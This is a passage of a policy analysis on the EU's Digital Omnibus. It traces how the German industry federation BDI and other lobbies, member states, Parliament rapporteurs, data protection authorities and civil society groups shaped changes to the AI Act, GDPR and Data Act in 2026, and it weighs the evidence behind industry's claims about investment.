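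The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss the text on 26 June, according to a document list of the Austrian Parliament (2026). The Czech lobby group AAVIT reported on 29 June that the item was taken off the agenda after Germany, Czechia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria asked for more time. Federations from all of these countries except Austria had signed the statement of 24 June. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that national lobbying helped. AAVIT credited a separate appeal organised by DIGITALEUROPE.

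The eight governments agreed on the delay more than on the substance. Germany, Italy, Austria and Portugal wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, as did France and Spain, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Czechia wanted the opposite and complained that the draft made the exemptions too widely applicable and undermined the Data Act, in comments that the Council of the EU circulated after a meeting on 15 June.

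Ireland took over the chair in July, and on 21 October the Council agreed on its position, which it announced in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. None of the other six governments that had asked for more time in June voted against it.

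The October text restored part of what the June protest had demanded. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article that lets companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop and run AI with personal data, as the Commission had proposed. People keep their right to object. Training material may contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties. The definition of personal data is unchanged, but pseudonymised data no longer count as personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone. The manufacturer of the press could therefore use the operator log without the GDPR applying, unless it analyses the log on the factory's behalf. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it is likely to pose a high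 risk to people.

The German government still considered trade secrets too weakly protected, according to Cornelißen. Two weeks before the vote, Austria had rejected the compromise in a government press release, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (APA-OTS, 2026). Austria said future Commission guidelines would not give companies enough legal certainty. It also asked for lighter switching duties for software and platform services and for easier use of non-personal product data in AI development. Both requests were close to what the BDI had asked for in February.

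The BDI may find Parliament harder to persuade than the Council. The law firm Simmons & Simmons compared the committees' drafts of June 2026. Brando Benifei, the rapporteur of the legal affairs committee, proposed deleting the Commission's new ground for refusing to share trade secrets. Alex Agius Saliba, his counterpart in the internal market committee, wanted authorities to review every refusal quickly, whereas the BDI wanted the manufacturer's own assessment to be enough. Both rapporteurs would also delete the Commission's exemptions for cloud contracts. The two lead committees' joint draft proposes no changes on trade secrets, which the firm takes as a sign that they accept the Commission's wording. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the Council only after that.

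## What do critics object to, and how do the BDI's arguments stand up?

Most critics of the Digital Omnibus criticize the Commission, national governments or US technology companies rather than the BDI, but many of their objections also apply to changes the BDI asked for. The BDI has good answers on overlapping product rules and weaker ones on what protects people during the delay. It has almost no evidence for its claim that the AI Act holds back investment.

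Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework* collected the first general criticisms in November 2025. The privacy group noyb spoke of "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", Amnesty International warned of illegal surveillance, and the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left in the European Parliament already planned to reject the proposals. More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions demanded an end to attempts to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules and the AI Act, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of consumer groups, had issued a warning before the bills came out, as MLex's *EU Digital Omnibus would roll back GDPR and AI Act protections* reported.

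### Delay and registration

The BDI argues that companies cannot comply with requirements that no finished standard explains. In its February paper, the BDI (2026) asked for fines to be delayed by 24 months as well. It did not discuss what would protect people in the meantime.

*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that the delay lets companies release risky systems for at least another year "without any safeguards". That is an overstatement, since the GDPR, anti-discrimination law, product safety law and the AI Act's bans still apply. For a job applicant, though, these laws mostly help after something has gone wrong. An applicant whom a recruitment tool rejects unfairly can sue, but until December 2027 the AI Act doesn't oblige the tool's provider to check the training data or to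 make human oversight possible.

The delay will affect some products well beyond that date. The Commission's draft exemption for existing models would allow a recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 to stay on the market without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The BDI wanted to move the wording that covers whole models from the recitals into the Act's binding articles. Many tools would probably lose the exemption, because software changes often. Even so, the exemption is a better argument against the delay than the claim that no safeguards exist.

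The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, were more measured in their joint opinion on the AI omnibus, adopted in January 2026. According to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026), they supported the aim of solving practical problems but insisted that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. Anna Pingen reports in the legal journal eucrim that they invited lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. The BDI wanted a 12-month grace period for those duties, and lawmakers ended up closer to the authorities' position.

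Delay may also be unfair to companies that prepared early. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, quote Maria Zerhusen of the company Empion, who said that firms that take the Act seriously "are at a clear disadvantage right now" because they spend heavily on understanding the law while others ignore it, since no authority enforces it yet. But Zerhusen also said that one can't simply start applying the Act while the national authorities are missing, which is close to the BDI's argument. The civil society groups in the same study opposed a general extension and preferred a temporary moratorium for small and medium-sized companies, which would have left large manufacturers with the original dates.

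The critics were more successful on registration, where lawmakers dropped a plan that the BDI had welcomed without giving a reason. The plan would have ended the registration of systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk. Registration in the public database lets outsiders see which providers have made that judgement. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the plan "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". The EDPB and the EDPS also raised concerns, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*.

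### Is product law enough?

The BDI's case for sector rules is more detailed. Holger Lösch complained in the BDI's *Europe needs AI that can scale in industry* that lawmakers too often treat industrial AI like "generic consumer applications" and add "a second layer of scrutiny" to product law. ZVEI, the electrical industry's association, likewise argued in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) that merging the two sections of Annex I would spare makers of industrial robots a costly double check.

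Nine organisations opposed the merger in an open letter of 11 March 2026, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). They included the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, the testing company DEKRA and the TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies. They did not name the BDI, but they rejected what it was asking for. They wrote that most EU product laws, such as those on toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment, contain no requirements specific to AI. The laws on machinery and medical devices cover some aspects of software, but according to the signatories they leave out central AI risks such as robustness, data quality and transparency. After a merger, lawmakers or the Commission would have to write AI requirements into one product law after another, with no guarantee of when or whether that would happen. Companies could then face different standards, timetables and tests,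 and so more bureaucracy than before. The signatories preferred guidelines on how the AI Act and product law fit together.

The TÜV-Verband's members and DEKRA earn money from testing, so they have an interest in strict checks. Their claim that product law has gaps still looks right for machinery. When lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law, which would make little sense if that law already covered them.

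The BDI also asked for more than its argument supports. It wanted to move or exclude all of Annex I, which covers toys and medical devices along with industrial robots. A robot in a fenced-off cell may well pose little risk to fundamental rights, but a diagnostic system that misses a disease more often in one ethnic group raises a question of discrimination as well as safety.

KAN (2026), a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, holds that manufacturers should first remove a danger through design or technical means, and rely on instructions or protective gear only where that isn't enough. For the metal press, this means the camera has to work, because a warning sign can't replace it. KAN therefore wanted the AI Act to keep its strict requirements, but it also welcomed a proposal to examine the manufacturer's quality management as part of the ordinary product check.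 Its position shows that one can support a single procedure, as the BDI does, without supporting weaker requirements.

Hacker and colleagues agree with the BDI more than with the testing companies. They point out that the AI Act requires "accuracy" from medical AI, which is often a misleading measure, while medical device law requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Manufacturers also face a conflict over timing. Medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law, whereas the AI Act seems to require the mark first. The study recommends moving sectors from Section A to Section B, but returning any sector whose law had no AI update by 2 August 2028, a safeguard the BDI did not propose. That would address the open letter's most serious objection, that the new requirements might never arrive.

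In April 2026 the member states, not Parliament, rejected weaker rules for industrial AI, which put them on course for open conflict with Parliament, according to Table.Media's *Council rejects concessions to Parliament* (2026). Shortly before the deal of 7 May, the TÜV-Verband repeated its warning of a patchwork, as heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reported, but it could not prevent machinery from being moved.

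### Personal data

noyb, the group around the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sharpened its criticism in September 2026, when a draft by the Irish Council presidency leaked. In noyb's *EU-Mitgliedstaaten planen „digitale Enteignung“ der Europäer im Interesse von KI-Unternehmen*, Schrems called the plan for AI training a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Under the draft, noyb argued, AI companies would need neither consent nor a case-by-case weighing of interests. They could use posts that people wrote on social networks decades ago, and data about people who were never their customers. noyb also attacked the German government for wanting to restrict people's rights to be informed and to have false data corrected. It did not mention the BDI.

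The BDI asked lawmakers to make clear that the new Article 88c is not limited to employee data, because companies also want to use customer and operational data for development, testing and quality assurance. It also asked them to use Article 88c as the basis for the AI Act's stricter rule on using sensitive data to counter bias, and warned that companies and public bodies may otherwise avoid using personal data they need to improve their AI. The maker of the press may need footage of hands to make the camera safer, which is a good reason to use personal data. But Article 88c would give a social network the same legal basis, and the BDI suggested no limit that would separate the two cases. The Council's October text keeps people's right to object, but this helps workers who know about the camera more than it helps people who don't know which AI company holds their old posts.

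In a second joint opinion, announced on 11 February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) backed simpler rules but raised key concerns, most seriously about the new definition of personal data, which the BDI supports. The Commission had presented the definition as a summary of existing case law. According to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*, the authorities replied that it goes beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, and they strongly urged lawmakers not to adopt it. They also opposed letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

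Under the Commission's wording, data would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient can identify the people concerned. The manufacturer of the press could therefore pass the operator log to a data broker without the GDPR applying to the manufacturer, even if the broker could work out who operator 14 is. The GDPR would bind the broker, but the worker might never learn that the broker has the log. The authorities are not neutral, since a narrower definition would shrink their remit, but they do have to apply the law every day.

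The EDPB and EDPS were milder than noyb on AI training. They supported the aim of clarifying legitimate interest but wanted improvements to the text, according to MediaLaws' *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion*. They also supported allowing the use of sensitive data to correct bias, but only where the bias could do serious harm. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl dismissed debiasing as an often ineffective technical fix that gives Big Tech more data. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller companies, told Hacker and colleagues that a company may be unable to prove its system is fair if it can't test the system with sensitive data.

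### Who influenced the omnibus?

In a January 2026 study, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with papers by Google, Microsoft, Meta and various associations. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), they examined eight major changes and found seven close to the positions of large technology companies. They also put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023.

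Some of the matches are close. Dot Europe, an association with Big Tech members, asked to end registration for systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed this. Others are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort", whereas the Commission proposed letting companies refuse when people abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. On automated decisions, the two groups themselves think that insurers had the decisive influence.

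Even a close match doesn't show who persuaded whom. The BDI doesn't appear in the study, yet it also wanted a delay and welcomed the end of registration, the new definition of personal data and Article 88c. The Commission may have listened to US platforms, to German manufacturers or to both, or it may have agreed with them for its own reasons. The two camps also overlap, since the big US companies are members of DIGITALEUROPE, which organised the joint letter the BDI signed in March 2026.

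On machinery, there are clearer signs of German industry's influence. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports that Germany led the push for the change and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for it at the Hannover trade fair in April, with Siemens executives beside him. Just before the final talks, the heads of Siemens, SAP, Airbus and four other companies published an open letter against overlapping rules for industrial AI. Machinery moved to Section B two weeks after the member states had rejected weaker rules. The BDI says that changes in the deal "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". This supports the case for industry influence, although a lobby group has an incentive to claim success. These events also don't show how much the BDI contributed compared with Siemens.

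Siemens also draws the sharpest criticism of German industry. After the deal, the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the company's supervisory board, its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the AI file for the Greens in the European Parliament, objected that "they fought hard against AI rules for themselves" and would now help decide how Europe uses AI (E&E News, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). The Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest but did not publish the findings.

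### Do the rules hold back investment?

In July 2025 the BDI (2025) wrote that "many companies" see regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to investment, and in 2026 Lösch spoke of "stalled investment". The BDI gave no figures for either claim.

The study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas comes closest to supplying evidence. Its empirical part draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers picked participants with a wide range of views, including civil society groups and companies in banking, health care, manufacturing and other sectors. Two researchers sorted the interview answers into themes. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published the study on 25 November 2025 with support from the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), according to the association's *Veröffentlichung der Studie “Simplifying” European AI Regulation*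 (2025). Kilian sits on the board of the association, which lobbies for relief from the AI Act.

The findings are mixed for the BDI. Some companies said they avoid high-risk AI even when this means losing business, and others reported slower development and reluctant customers. Participants also said that some investors avoid AI companies because of the rules. But participants broadly welcomed the Act, and the researchers concluded that the Act itself "is not the main obstacle". Companies struggle most with overlapping laws. The bank N26 estimated that its existing risk rules cover about 90 percent of the AI Act's conformity assessment. The forklift maker Jungheinrich supported limits on misuse but complained that it would have to write and update 20 or 50 documents.

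This is decent evidence that the problems exist and of how they arise, and it supports the BDI's complaint about double regulation better than its complaint about the Act as a whole. It can't show how common the problems are, because the sample is small and not random. The evidence about investors is weaker still, because the study reports what participants said about funders, without data on investments that fell through or a comparison with similar companies outside the EU.

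The cost figures also need care. KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites savings of up to €5 billion as a sign of "the genuine scale of the problem". But the Commission gave that figure for the wider package and expected the AI omnibus alone to save less than a tenth as much. Compliance savings also don't show how much more companies would invest.

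According to a survey reported by the newspaper junge Welt, 65 percent of industrial companies in Germany already use AI in production, against 61 percent in the EU and 56 percent worldwide. So the rules have not kept AI out of German factories. This doesn't necessarily contradict the BDI, because the survey measured use, not investment, and much of this AI is probably not high-risk. The survey also can't show how many companies would use AI under lighter rules. The same article reports that Siemens chief Roland Busch threatened to redirect planned AI investment if the Act stayed as it was. A company might well carry out such a threat, but Busch made it while lobbying for a change in the law.

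The high-risk duties have not begun, so no one can yet measure their effect on investment. Any effect so far must come from companies' expectations and the cost of preparing. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights organisation, made this point to Hacker and colleagues against the claim that the Act stifles innovation. It applies equally to the claim that the Act does no harm. Because of the delay, neither side can test its view against experience before December 2027.
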